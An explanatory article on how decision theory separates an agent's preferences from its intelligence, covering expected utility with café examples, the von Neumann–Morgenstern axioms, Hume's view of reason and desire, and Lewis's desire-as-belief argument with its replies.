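# Preferences and intelligence in utility-function models of agents

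## What is the difference between what an agent wants and how well it gets it?

In decision theory and economics, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Theorists commonly describe an agent in two parts. The first is what the agent wants, which utility theory represents as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The second is whatever turns those wants into results, such as knowledge of the world, planning and follow-through. Two people who want the same thing can differ greatly in how often they get it, and two equally able people can work towards opposite ends. This division goes back at least to David Hume, who thought that reason serves our wants but cannot supply them. The mathematics of choice that economists took up in the 1940s relies on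 the same division.

### The parts of the description

An outcome is a way things might turn out, and a preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome against another. An agent has a final preference for something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental preference for something it wants because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who would rather be dry than wet. That preference is final, but the walker's preference for taking an umbrella is instrumental, and a good weather forecast would remove it.

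A belief is the probability an agent assigns to a possible state of the world. A constraint is anything that limits which actions or outcomes are available, such as money, time, physics or computing power. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. The planner is whatever produces the policy from the utility function, including any errors and biases in that process.

Expected utility theory joins these parts with a single rule: choose the available action with the highest sum of probability times utility. For an action *a*,

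EU(*a*) = sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*).

Suppose an agent wants a hot drink. It assigns a utility of 10 to coffee, 6 to tea, and 0 to nothing. Café A has coffee half the time and otherwise has nothing. Café B always has tea. The expected utility of going to A is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and that of going to B is 6, so the agent goes to B.

Only the utilities of 10, 6 and 0 describe what this agent wants. The probability of one-half is a belief, the opening hours of the two cafés are a constraint, and the planner does the multiplying, comparing and walking. The totals of 5 and 6 mix the agent's tastes with its beliefs. On this division, intelligence is the capacity to satisfy given preferences under real constraints. It includes the accuracy of the beliefs and the quality of the planning, but not the three utilities or the opening hours. This definition is narrow,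 and people dispute it.

### Four agents at café A

Now change one part at a time. Each of the changes below sends the agent to A instead of B.

| What changes | Expected utility of A, by the agent's own beliefs | Expected utility of B | What would send the agent back to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: it thinks A has coffee with probability 0.9 | 9 | 6 | Telling it the true odds |
| Preference: tea is worth 4 to it | 5 | 4 | A pastry at B, worth 2 to it |
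| Constraint: B has shut for the day | 5 | not available | Reopening B |
| Planning: it enters the first café it passes, which is A | 5, but it never works this out | 6, likewise | Making B the first café on the street |

The four agents' behaviour looks the same to a bystander, but the agents differ in how much each loses by its own preferences. The agent with the false belief accepts a gamble worth 5 at the true odds when it could have had a certain 6, so it loses 1 on average. The agent that walks into the first café loses the same amount because it doesn't use its beliefs, although they are accurate. The agent that values tea at 4 loses nothing. A is the right café for it, and calling its choice a mistake would mean judging it by someone else's preferences. The agent that finds B shut also does as well as anyone could.

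So at most two of the four fall short in intelligence, and even the false belief may come from a misleading sign in A's window. The planning failure is also ambiguous, because an agent with ten seconds to spare may have no time to compare cafés. The shortage of time is then a constraint, and the shortcut may be a sensible response to it. Work on bounded rationality, or choosing well with limited time, memory and computation, starts from cases like this.

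One day's result is a poor guide to how well an agent chooses. Half the time, the misinformed agent finds coffee worth 10 at A, while the agent that chose correctly gets a drink worth 6 at B. A choice's grade under the rule is its average value over the possible outcomes, so it doesn't depend on luck.

### Why anyone wants the separation

The main practical reason is in the last column of the table, where each remedy works on exactly one of the four agents. Someone who knew the parts could predict which agent will respond to news, which to a reopened door and which to a change in the order of the shops. If they had recorded only that all four go to A, they would predict that all four will keep going there whatever happens.

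Whether to inform an agent or bargain with it also depends on which part explains its choice. Adding the pastry, worth 2, raises café B to 6 for the agent that values tea at 4. That is more than A's 5, so the agent switches. The misinformed agent now values B at 8 but wrongly expects 9 from A, so it stays at A. To change its choice with an offer alone, B would have to add something worth more than 3, though telling it the true odds would be enough. Telling the first agent the odds would change nothing, because it already knows them. Likewise, better information settles disagreements between people that come from different beliefs, but those that come from different final preferences need a trade or a compromise.

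Separating what an agent wants from how well it gets it lets engineers write down a goal before anyone knows how to reach it. A chess program can score a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, and engineers can keep that scoring when they replace a weak search with a strong one. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a reward function usually stands in for preferences, scoring situations or steps one at a time.

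*Values*, an entry in a wiki on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), lists a representation of values among an agent's key components, with the utility function as the standard, idealised form. The entry adds that an agent's values have to refer to things in its own model of the world, which creates a difficulty when learning changes the model. If the café agent discovers that its concept of coffee covers both ordinary and decaffeinated coffee, the utility of 10 it assigned to coffee no longer determines which to look for. So even though the goal is formally separate from the agent's abilities, it still depends on the agent's concepts.

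### Where the numbers come from

A ranking alone would not have been enough to choose a café, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. The ranking "coffee over tea over nothing" fits utilities of 10, 6 and 0 as well as 10, 4 and 0, but the agent would choose a different café under each set.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer, which is to ask the agent about gambles, as Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926. The agent chooses between a guaranteed tea and a lottery between coffee and nothing, and we vary the chance of coffee until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 60 per cent, then on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and coffee is worth 10, tea is worth 6. An agent to whom tea is worth 4 is indifferent at 40 per cent. Café A is a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of coffee, so the first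 agent turns it down and the second takes it.

The method gives consistent numbers only if the agent's answers hang together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the exact conditions, four axioms on preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one of them as high as the other. It may be indifferent, but it always has an answer.
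- **Transitivity.** If tea is at least as good as nothing, and coffee at least as good as tea, then coffee is at least as good as nothing.
- **Continuity.** If tea ranks between nothing and coffee, then some mixture of nothing and coffee is exactly as good as tea.
- **Independence.** If coffee is at least as good as tea, then swapping coffee for tea as one prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prizes are.

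Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The proof also assumes that every mixture of lotteries is itself a lottery, and that when one lottery has another as its prize, the agent considers only the overall chance of each outcome. The function summarises preferences the agent already has. The agent doesn't need to calculate expected utilities, and whether a real agent contains anything like the function is a separate question.

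The usual defence of the transitivity axiom is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that the collector will pay something for every preferred swap, however many times they have already paid. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small risk of death for ten dollars, which sounds absurd, but people do take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Completeness is harder to defend. Many philosophers think that a person can rationally have no view on how two very different goods compare.

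The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets. Option one pays $2,400 on every ticket. Option two pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people switch to option two. By independence, the change should not matter, because it affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same as each other, both before and after. No utility function on the money prizes can produce both choices. The switch could be a mistake in the planner, or these people's preferences could include something the prizes leave out, such as the regret of missing a sure thing. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right.

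### Why utility has no natural zero or unit

The choice of 0 for nothing and 10 for coffee was arbitrary. If we double every utility and add 3, coffee becomes 23, tea 15 and nothing 3. Café A now scores 13 and café B 15, so the agent still goes to B. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and then adding a constant, which mathematicians call a positive linear transformation, never changes the agent's preference between two lotteries. It also preserves the ratios of differences between utilities. The step from nothing to tea is one and a half times the step from tea to coffee on both scales (6 against 4, then 12 against 8). Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

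Squaring the numbers, by contrast, turns 10, 6 and 0 into 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the order but gives A 50 and B 36, and so picks the wrong café. Even so, the choice of scale is a convention, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 in a passage that the philosopher John Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*. We could keep the squared numbers and say that the agent maximises the expected square root of utility, which would describe its behaviour just as well, only more clumsily. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is more convenient, but that is no evidence that the 10 measures an amount of pleasure or of anything else inside the agent.

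Saying that coffee is worth 10 therefore means nothing until two other outcomes also have numbers, and one agent's 10 has no fixed relation to another's. Two people may rank every lottery identically even though one finds the options anything from hellish to wonderful and the other finds them all more or less bad.

### What people mean by "utility function"

Much confusion arises because the word "utility" has changed its meaning. For Jeremy Bentham and the classical utilitarians, utility was pleasure or happiness. Economists inherited that sense, in which a person prefers coffee because it gives more pleasure. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure and that social scientists should keep to rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), his argument reversed the order of explanation, so that preference became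 the basic notion and utility came to mean a number that represents it.

Economists still use "utility" in the older sense, to mean a person's wellbeing, when they add up the good that a policy does, and Broome argues that they then slide from one meaning to the other. If a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility were her wellbeing, one unit of benefit for sure would have to be as good for her as an even chance of two units or none, and risk to her own good could never count against a gamble. That is a substantial claim about what is good for people, and no theorem about consistent preferences establishes it.

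Other uses of "utility" are about behaviour. David Friedman writes in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"* that, for an economist, a utility function describes how a person will act, so apples have more utility than oranges if the person would choose the apple. Engineers use the term for a formula they write into a program, which may or may not match what anybody wants. People in all these fields also sometimes assign utilities to actions, as if the 5 and 6 for the two cafés were the same kind of number as the 10, 6 and 0 for the drinks.

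The behavioural sense of preference makes it hardest to separate what an agent wants from how well it gets it. If preferring something just means choosing it, then all three agents that could have gone to B but went to A prefer A, including the one that walked through the first door without thinking, so its poor planning no longer counts as a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. Separating wanting from getting requires something like this second sense, with utilities attached to outcomes that the agent cares about for their own sake.

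### Desires and preferences

Decision theorists often say, loosely, that a utility function represents an agent's desires. A desire is a state that moves an agent to make the world a certain way, and it can concern a single thing, whereas a preference always compares two. Someone may desire both coffee and tea, which doesn't settle which she will order. Someone may also prefer a headache to a broken leg without desiring either.

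Alexander Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, argues that desires have a zero point and an intensity that can be compared between people, and that preferences have neither. He is arguing against the view that right action maximises everybody's total satisfaction of desire. Such a total needs a zero to separate people whose desires are on the whole satisfied from people whose desires are on the whole frustrated. Preferences have no zero, since adding a constant to every utility leaves them unchanged. The total also needs an intensity that can be compared between people. If you and I both prefer a brownie to ice cream, I by a lot and you by a little, and those are the only two outcomes, we rank every lottery between them in the same way. A utilitarian with one brownie and one serving of ice cream to share out would want to give me the brownie, but our preferences alone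 give no reason to.

A third outcome, getting no dessert, would reveal a little more, because each of us could say how large a risk of it we would take to have the brownie instead of the ice cream. But the answers would place the brownie only on each person's own scale, so Pruss's point still holds. He doubts that numbers can capture intensity of desire at all. This matters to anyone weighing one agent's wants against another's, but it hardly matters for predicting the café agent, which would still go to B if it wanted every drink twice as much.

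## Can reasoning alone create or correct a desire?

If reasoning belongs only to the part of an agent that turns wants into results, then reasoning alone should not change what the agent wants for its own sake. It could still change instrumental preferences, as when a walker sees a forecast of dry weather and no longer wants an umbrella. David Hume gave the classic argument for this view, and most of his opponents reject only some of its steps.

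### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He used "passion" to mean both desires and emotions.

Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. One deals with abstract relations, as mathematics does, and affects what people do only when it helps answer a practical question. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The other kind deals with causes and effects. A person who expects pleasure from something is drawn to it and to whatever would bring it about, and reasoning shows him what would bring it about. But if he cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other will not move him. So reasoning only directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else.

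Hume then argued that reasoning can't restrain a passion, because only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back and reasoning produces no impulses. He thought that when people describe a fight between reason and passion, a calm passion is opposing another passion. Calm passions such as kindness to children and the love of life usually cause so little agitation that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. His best-known line, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", comes from this discussion.

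Hume's other argument is that a passion, unlike a judgement, represents nothing and so can't be true or false. Being angry, he claimed, no more refers to an object than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Since being contrary to reason means misrepresenting how things are, a passion can be unreasonable only through a judgement that comes with it. This happens when the passion rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it isn't. Without such an error, Hume saw nothing contrary to reason even in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

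Hume therefore allowed reasoning to correct a great many desires, but only by correcting beliefs. His argument from cause and effect assumes that reasoning only traces connections between things, whether or not the person cares about them. Anyone who thinks reasoning can also show that something is worth caring about will reject that premise. The problem with his argument from truth is that desires seem to represent something. A desire for coffee is about coffee, in a way that being five feet tall isn't about anything. Hume's successors had to explain how a desire can be about something and still be neither true nor false.

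### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the usual explanation in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has made a mistake and should correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire sets a standard for the world to fit, so having no butter doesn't show that a desire for butter is false.

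Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned the metaphor into a claim about how mental states behave. A belief that there is butter in the fridge tends to disappear when the believer looks and sees none. A desire that there be butter in the fridge tends to survive the same sight, and it disposes the person to go and buy some. His argument for Hume's conclusion then runs as follows:

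1. To have a reason that motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. Being in a state that the world has to fit is desiring.
4. So every motivating reason includes a desire.

Law writes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that this Humean view is more or less standard in the philosophy of mind. Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had neither identified the central issue nor given arguments that would settle it in Hume's favour.

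Much depends on how broadly the third premise uses the word "desire". Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, so Smith switched to a broader term, "pro-attitude". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, the Humean claim that every action has a desire behind it becomes true by definition.

A definition that some states could fail to meet would avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) attributes one to Smith, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. But some states that meet this definition are plainly not desires. In an example from Dennis Stampe, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he tends to serve that way.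 He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Some philosophers therefore add that producing action must be the state's biological function, which rules out the tennis player's belief. It doesn't rule out a judgement that something is good, if moving people to act is part of the biological function of such judgements.

### From "I want to go north" to dinner

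The economist Herbert Simon used logic to reach a position close to Hume's. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he compared reasoning to a formal system, which can't produce conclusions without premises. A conclusion about what to do needs at least one premise about what to value, and facts alone can't supply that premise. He called reason "a gun for hire". Neil Sinhababu defends a similar claim about psychology, that reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if a desire was among its premises. Simon's point about logic doesn't establish this psychological claim, since a person's thoughts can lead from a belief to a new want whether or not the step is valid.

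A commenter in an online discussion gave an example that shows how much this view can explain. The commenter suggested that the sentence "I want to go north" usually mixes a preference with a belief, and that removing the beliefs one at a time eventually reveals the true preference. The table follows the commenter's chain and adds, for each want, news that would cancel it.

| What the person says she wants | The belief it depends on | News that would cancel it |
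|---|---|---|
| To go north | The grocery store is north of here | The store is to the south |
| To go to the grocery store | The store has food | The store has sold out |
| To get some food | Buying food will lead to an interesting meal | A friend is already cooking one |
| To eat something interesting today | None given | None given |

The first three wants are instrumental preferences, and the last is final. Reasoning can reverse the first three within seconds, as Hume would have expected. The example also shows why a list of someone's stated wants is a bad guide to her utility function. A planner that took "go north" as the goal would keep walking after passing the store.

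The commenter then proposed that if a preference changes as a result of reasoning or reflection, it was never a preference. When others asked whether people must then keep the same preferences from birth to death, the commenter answered that "preference" is a term we define because it is useful. In the commenter's view, descriptions with stable preferences tend to be simpler, and if a person's behaviour contradicts such a description, we settle for one with different preferences at different times.

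The case of the café agent helps show whether the rule could ever turn out false. The agent is indifferent between tea for certain and a 60 per cent chance of coffee. It spends an hour thinking, learns nothing new about cafés or drinks, and is now indifferent at 40 per cent. Its original ranking passed every test that decision theory has for a preference. A defender of the rule has to say that some belief changed during the hour, perhaps about how much the agent would enjoy the tea. If there is separate evidence of such a belief, for instance in the agent's predictions about its own enjoyment, the defender has discovered something about the agent. But if the only evidence is that the ranking changed, the rule is true by definition.

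Defining a preference as a desire that reasoning cannot change has an odd consequence. If two people feel and choose alike today, but a book persuades one of them to want something else next year, only the other has a preference today. The definition also makes Hume's thesis empty, because no desire that reasoning changed could count as a counterexample.

It is still a good empirical claim that when reflection changes a want, it usually does so by correcting a belief, while a steadier want behind it stays the same. This probably describes much of everyday deliberation. But another participant objected that people can acquire a taste for coffee, or deliberately cultivate one. That taste comes mostly from repeated drinking, so the example doesn't show that reasoning alone can change a final preference, but it does show that people can reason about which final preferences to acquire.

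### Deliberating about ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that we do deliberate about ends, because we hardly ever have only one. Someone choosing a career may care about both security and independence, and she can't work out how much of one to give up for the other just by learning about causes and effects. A Humean can answer that the rate at which she would trade them is already in her utility function, and that she discovers it by deliberating. This is plausible if she simply hasn't thought about the question before, but less so if she would have reached a different rate by thinking about it on another day, because then there may have been no settled rate to find.

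In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson describes one way such reasoning can go, which he calls specification. It makes a vague end more definite. Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to be a good friend, and a friend asks her for a dishonestly flattering reference. She concludes that the friendship she wants includes honesty. Honest friendship is what she now takes her old end to be, not a means to it as the road north was a means to the grocery store. She can defend the change by showing how well it fits with the other things she cares about.

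Expected utility theory also requires preferences to fit together, but it requires less. Under its axioms, the stamp collector with circular preferences must give up at least one of them, but the axioms don't determine which. Richardson expects considerations of fit to settle more of that choice. His cases count against the idea that reasoning leaves final ends unchanged, but they don't refute Sinhababu's weaker rule, because the woman's reasoning had a desire among its premises from the start.

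In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that people learn what is worth wanting from experience, much as they learn general facts from particular cases, with their pleasure or boredom as the evidence. On this view, a man who spends ten years becoming a lawyer and finds the work dull learns something about what is worth wanting from his boredom. The rival description, using the grocery-store method, is that he always wanted interesting work and wrongly believed that the law would provide it.

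The two descriptions differ when someone meets a kind of thing that none of her existing wants covers. A Humean can say that she always wanted pleasant experiences in general, and that the new activity is only a means to them. But this assumes that people want particular things only for the pleasure in them, which is a substantial psychological claim, and the coffee drinker in the online discussion rejected it. He thought the analysis of the desire should stop at the experience of drinking coffee, which people want for itself because it is pleasant.

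In Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, a person can form a preference through deliberation that she didn't have before. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may find that neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a thousand dollars to the lawyer's salary would make law better, but often it doesn't. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang concluded that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". She argues that a person can resolve a choice of this kind by committing herself to one option, which gives her a new reason for it.

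Until then this person violates the completeness axiom, since she neither ranks the careers nor is indifferent between them. No single utility function represents her before the choice, though one may afterwards. This is awkward for a model in which a planner receives a finished utility function and works out what to do. It is less awkward for Hume, because Chang says that the person's reasons don't settle the choice and that she settles it by an act of will. A Humean can therefore agree that the new preference came from deliberating but deny that it came from reasoning.

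### Beliefs that motivate

The opponents considered so far mostly start from something the person already wants, but Thomas Nagel and John McDowell denied that she needs to start there. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel granted that anyone who acts on purpose has some desire to do what she is doing, but denied that this desire must explain the action. Suppose a woman buys food today because she expects to be hungry tomorrow, though she has no appetite now. On Nagel's view, she wants to provide for tomorrow because she sees tomorrow's hunger as a reason to shop, and she needed no earlier desire to motivate her.

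Humeans reply that she has a calm, long-standing desire for her own future comfort, and that a person without this desire would foresee the hunger and still stay at home. Nagel would agree that such a person is possible, but he and the Humeans disagree about whether that person is making a mistake. Nagel thought so, because the person fails to treat his future self as being as real as his present self.

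McDowell argued in a 1978 paper that a kind person's way of seeing a situation can be enough to move her. She notices that a guest is shy and needs drawing into the conversation, and she needs no separate wish to be kind in order to act. Another guest might report all the same facts and do nothing. McDowell answers that this guest doesn't really see the situation as the kind person does. This looks like the commenter's rule in reverse. If being unmoved is enough to show that someone lacks the right view of things, then nothing could count as a counterexample to the claim that the right view always motivates, and the claim has correspondingly little content.

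The newsletter article *Moral Motivation* makes a narrower claim that is easier to assess. It argues that Hume's thesis is true of most beliefs, but not of beliefs about what is good. Suppose a traveller at a station believes that the airport train is about to leave. That belief gives her no reason to board or to stay on the platform unless she also wants to reach the airport or avoid it. On this account, the belief that going to the airport would be good is different because it already singles out a goal.

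Smith argued that no belief can play this double role. If one state had both directions of fit, then when the agent saw that things were not as the state represented them, it would have to disappear as a belief and persist as a desire. But an opponent can avoid the contradiction by giving the two roles different contents. The traveller should remain moved to go to the airport while she is still at the station, and her belief should disappear if she finds out that going would not be good.

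Humeans also point to severely depressed people, who may still believe that it would be good to see their friends but have no desire to do so. Such cases are strong evidence that the belief and the desire are distinct states, but they don't settle whether a fully rational person would have one without the other. Smith himself accepted that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires.

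The philosopher David Lewis took up this dispute in a 1988 paper, *Desire as belief* (reprinted as Lewis 1999). He imagines a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, to hire him. An anti-Humean says that a belief has moved you against all your desires. Lewis answered that your desire to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though it is cold and your desire for Neiss's company is warm. Hume made the same point about calm passions. Lewis then tried to show mathematically that one simple version of the anti-Humean view conflicts with decision theory.

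### Lewis's result

The version he chose is that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let A be any statement about how things might turn out, such as "Meane gets the job", and let V(A) be how much the agent wants it to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis ignored degrees of goodness for simplicity. His desire-as-belief thesis is then

V(A) = P(A is good).

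Decision theory already has a rule for V(A). It is the expected utility rule from the café example, applied to any statement and not only to actions, so it averages over all the detailed ways in which A could come true:

V(A) = sum, over all complete situations *w*, of P(*w* given A) × *u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is the value of the complete situation. The thesis adds a second way of fixing the same number, and the two have to keep agreeing as the agent learns.

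Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, lays out the derivation. Suppose the agent learns that A is true and nothing else. By the standard Bayesian rule, called conditionalisation, her new probability for anything is her old probability for it given A. The weights in the average for V(A) were probabilities given A to begin with, so V(A) doesn't change. But the desire-as-belief thesis must also hold after the news, when her probability that A is good has become her old probability that A is good given A. It follows that

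P(A is good given A) = P(A is good).

In other words, learning whether Meane gets the job must not change the agent's probability that this would be good. Her probabilities might start out that way, but further learning can easily disturb them. Suppose a voter gives equal probability to the four possibilities in the table. A colleague who is never wrong then rules out the one in which Meane gets the job and this is good. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses news of this form in its short version of the proof.

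| Possibility | Probability before the news | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not be good if he did | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before the news, the probability that hiring Meane is good was one-half, both unconditionally and given that he gets the job. Afterwards it is one-third unconditionally, but zero given that he gets the job. The voter now can't follow both the desire-as-belief thesis and the averaging rule. She should want Meane to get the job to degree one-third under the thesis, but to degree zero under the rule, because hiring him is bad in every remaining possibility in which he gets the job.

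Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help. If the voter had started 90 per cent sure that hiring Meane would be good, and still gave him an even chance of being hired, the same news would leave the two figures at about 0.82 and 0. Lewis concluded that a rational agent must be free to update her beliefs in the Bayesian way, so he rejected the desire-as-belief thesis.

### Ways out

Several replies attack the step at which learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), point out that this step fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. Jeffrey measured a statement's value by how welcome it would be to learn that it is true, and gave a value of zero to news that the agent already has. As she becomes certain that Meane has the job, the value of that news therefore approaches zero, however much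 she hoped for it. Williams gets the opposite answer because he holds the values of complete situations fixed and never resets the zero. Bradley and Stefánsson don't use this point to defend the simple thesis, since they have other grounds for rejecting every version with only two levels of goodness.

Bradley and List accept that the proof works for news like the colleague's, but deny that it counts against the thesis. The colleague's message mixes a fact about who gets the job with a judgement about what is good. After hearing it, the voter has good reason to change her view of Meane's appointment if she learns that it has happened. If an agent's beliefs about facts are independent of her beliefs about values, and she learns only facts, then desire as belief and unchanging desires can both be true. Bradley and List don't claim that people can always separate the two kinds of belief. Williams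 makes a related suggestion, that some statements may never be all that anyone learns, so a proof that relies on an agent learning only such a statement may not apply to any possible agent.

Lewis assumed that "Meane's getting the job is good" stands for one fixed proposition whatever the agent thinks. In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit let the proposition vary with her state of mind, as it would if "good" meant "something I approve of". The proposition may then change when her probabilities do, and Lewis's proof fails. Lewis had seen this possibility but thought it too easy a way around his proof, because the proposition then need not be about objective goodness. Another familiar worry is that two people who seem to disagree about Meane would each only be reporting their own approval. Hájek and Pettit answer that if both assume their minds work alike, a difference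 in approval is a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to argue about.

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek had suggested another escape in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), measuring desire by causal decision theory. That theory weights outcomes by what A would bring about rather than by what A is evidence for. Given what the colleague said, Meane's getting the job is evidence that the appointment was bad, but it need not make the appointment bad. Williams argues that the contradiction can still return, because the causal weights can equal the ordinary conditional probabilities for an agent who is already certain of the relevant causal facts. One formulation of causal decision theory blocks his version of the proof, but he objects to that formulation for other reasons.

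John Broome revises the thesis in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991). He says that a rational person wants something in proportion to its expected goodness, and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. The expected goodness of A is an average over the complete situations in which A is true, so it has the same form as the averaging rule and can't conflict with it. In the example it gives zero, which seems right for an appointment that is certain to be bad if it happens. But an anti-Humean loses the direct link between wanting something and believing that thing itself to be good. Only beliefs about the goodness of complete situations enter the average, and hardly anybody giving money to charity has such a belief in mind.

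Huw Price proposed a smaller repair in 1989, replacing P(A is good) with P(A is good given A). This too gives zero in the example, and the proof doesn't apply to it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that the original thesis already amounted to something like this. Let H be the statement that something good happens, by the agent's own standards. A rational agent is certain that H would be good and that its opposite would not, so by the thesis she gives them values of 1 and 0. The averaging rule then implies that V(A) is always P(H given A). If so, "A is good" already contains a condition, and treating it as an independent statement, as in the table, begs the question against the thesis. Campbell admits that an earlier argument by Lewis poses a difficulty. It concludes that no statement can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability in this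 way. If Lewis was right, no statement can serve as "A is good", but Campbell considers that earlier work controversial.

Lewis's reply to Price, as Campbell reconstructs it, depends on separating two Humean claims. One is that an agent's beliefs don't fix its desires. The other is that two rational agents with the same initial probabilities and the same evidence can still want different things. Price's formula, Lewis thought, gives up both, because it comes to the same as

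V(A) = P(G given A),

where G says that something objectively good happens. Campbell replies that each agent may have its own standard in place of G, in which case the formula gives up only the first claim.

The second claim matters more to anyone who expects capable agents to have very different goals, as supporters of the orthogonality thesis do. Lewis didn't try to prove it. He called the formula with a single objective G comparatively simple and unproblematic, and his mathematics doesn't rule that formula out. An agent that followed the formula would satisfy decision theory, as would an agent that cared only about its finger. If the second agent is making a mistake, an account of what is good has to explain why, because the rules of expected utility don't.

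## Does expected utility theory itself separate values from beliefs?

Hume and his opponents argued about whether beliefs can produce desires, but they all assumed that agents have both. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), the cryptographer Wei Dai asked why preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. People are quicker to call beliefs right or wrong than values, so it matters which of an agent's attitudes count as beliefs and which as values. Expected utility theory seems to separate the two by representing beliefs with a probability function and values with a utility function. But Dai asked why human preferences fit the theory even roughly, and why we describe them with one pair of functions when other pairs would fit just as well.

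The usual justifications of expected utility theory start with an agent's preferences and derive its probabilities and utilities from them, as Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. If the preferences allow several pairs of probabilities and utilities, this kind of justification doesn't settle what the agent believes or what it wants. The other pairs would hardly matter if we knew the agent's probabilities and utilities first and then worked out what it should prefer, which is how people who apply the theory often imagine it working.

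### Valuing each possible world separately

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, but an agent usually has to form its own. In that setting, the independence axiom means that which outcome you prefer in one possible world doesn't depend on what you think happens in the others.

Dai illustrates it with three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange depending on how a coin has landed. If you like apples at least as much as oranges however the coin landed, the transparent apple box gives you fruit at least as good in both worlds and saves you the penny. Dai conceded that independence also allows you to want an apple if the coin landed heads and an orange if it landed tails. But it doesn't allow you to prefer both an opaque box with that arrangement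 and one with the reverse to each of the transparent boxes, because in each world the two opaque boxes together hold the same fruit as the two transparent ones.

Some people seem to have preferences that violate independence. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child outright, and she doesn't mind which child gets heads. The usual defence of independence is to redescribe the outcomes, so that getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. This is like adding regret to the prizes in Allais's lotteries.

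Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, had argued that anyone who violates the independence axiom becomes a money pump. Dai was not convinced, because a money pump needs circular preferences and the mother's need not be circular. In later arguments, such a person faces a sequence of choices, but these arguments assume that once the coin has landed she ignores how she got there. She can reply that the toss made the result fair.

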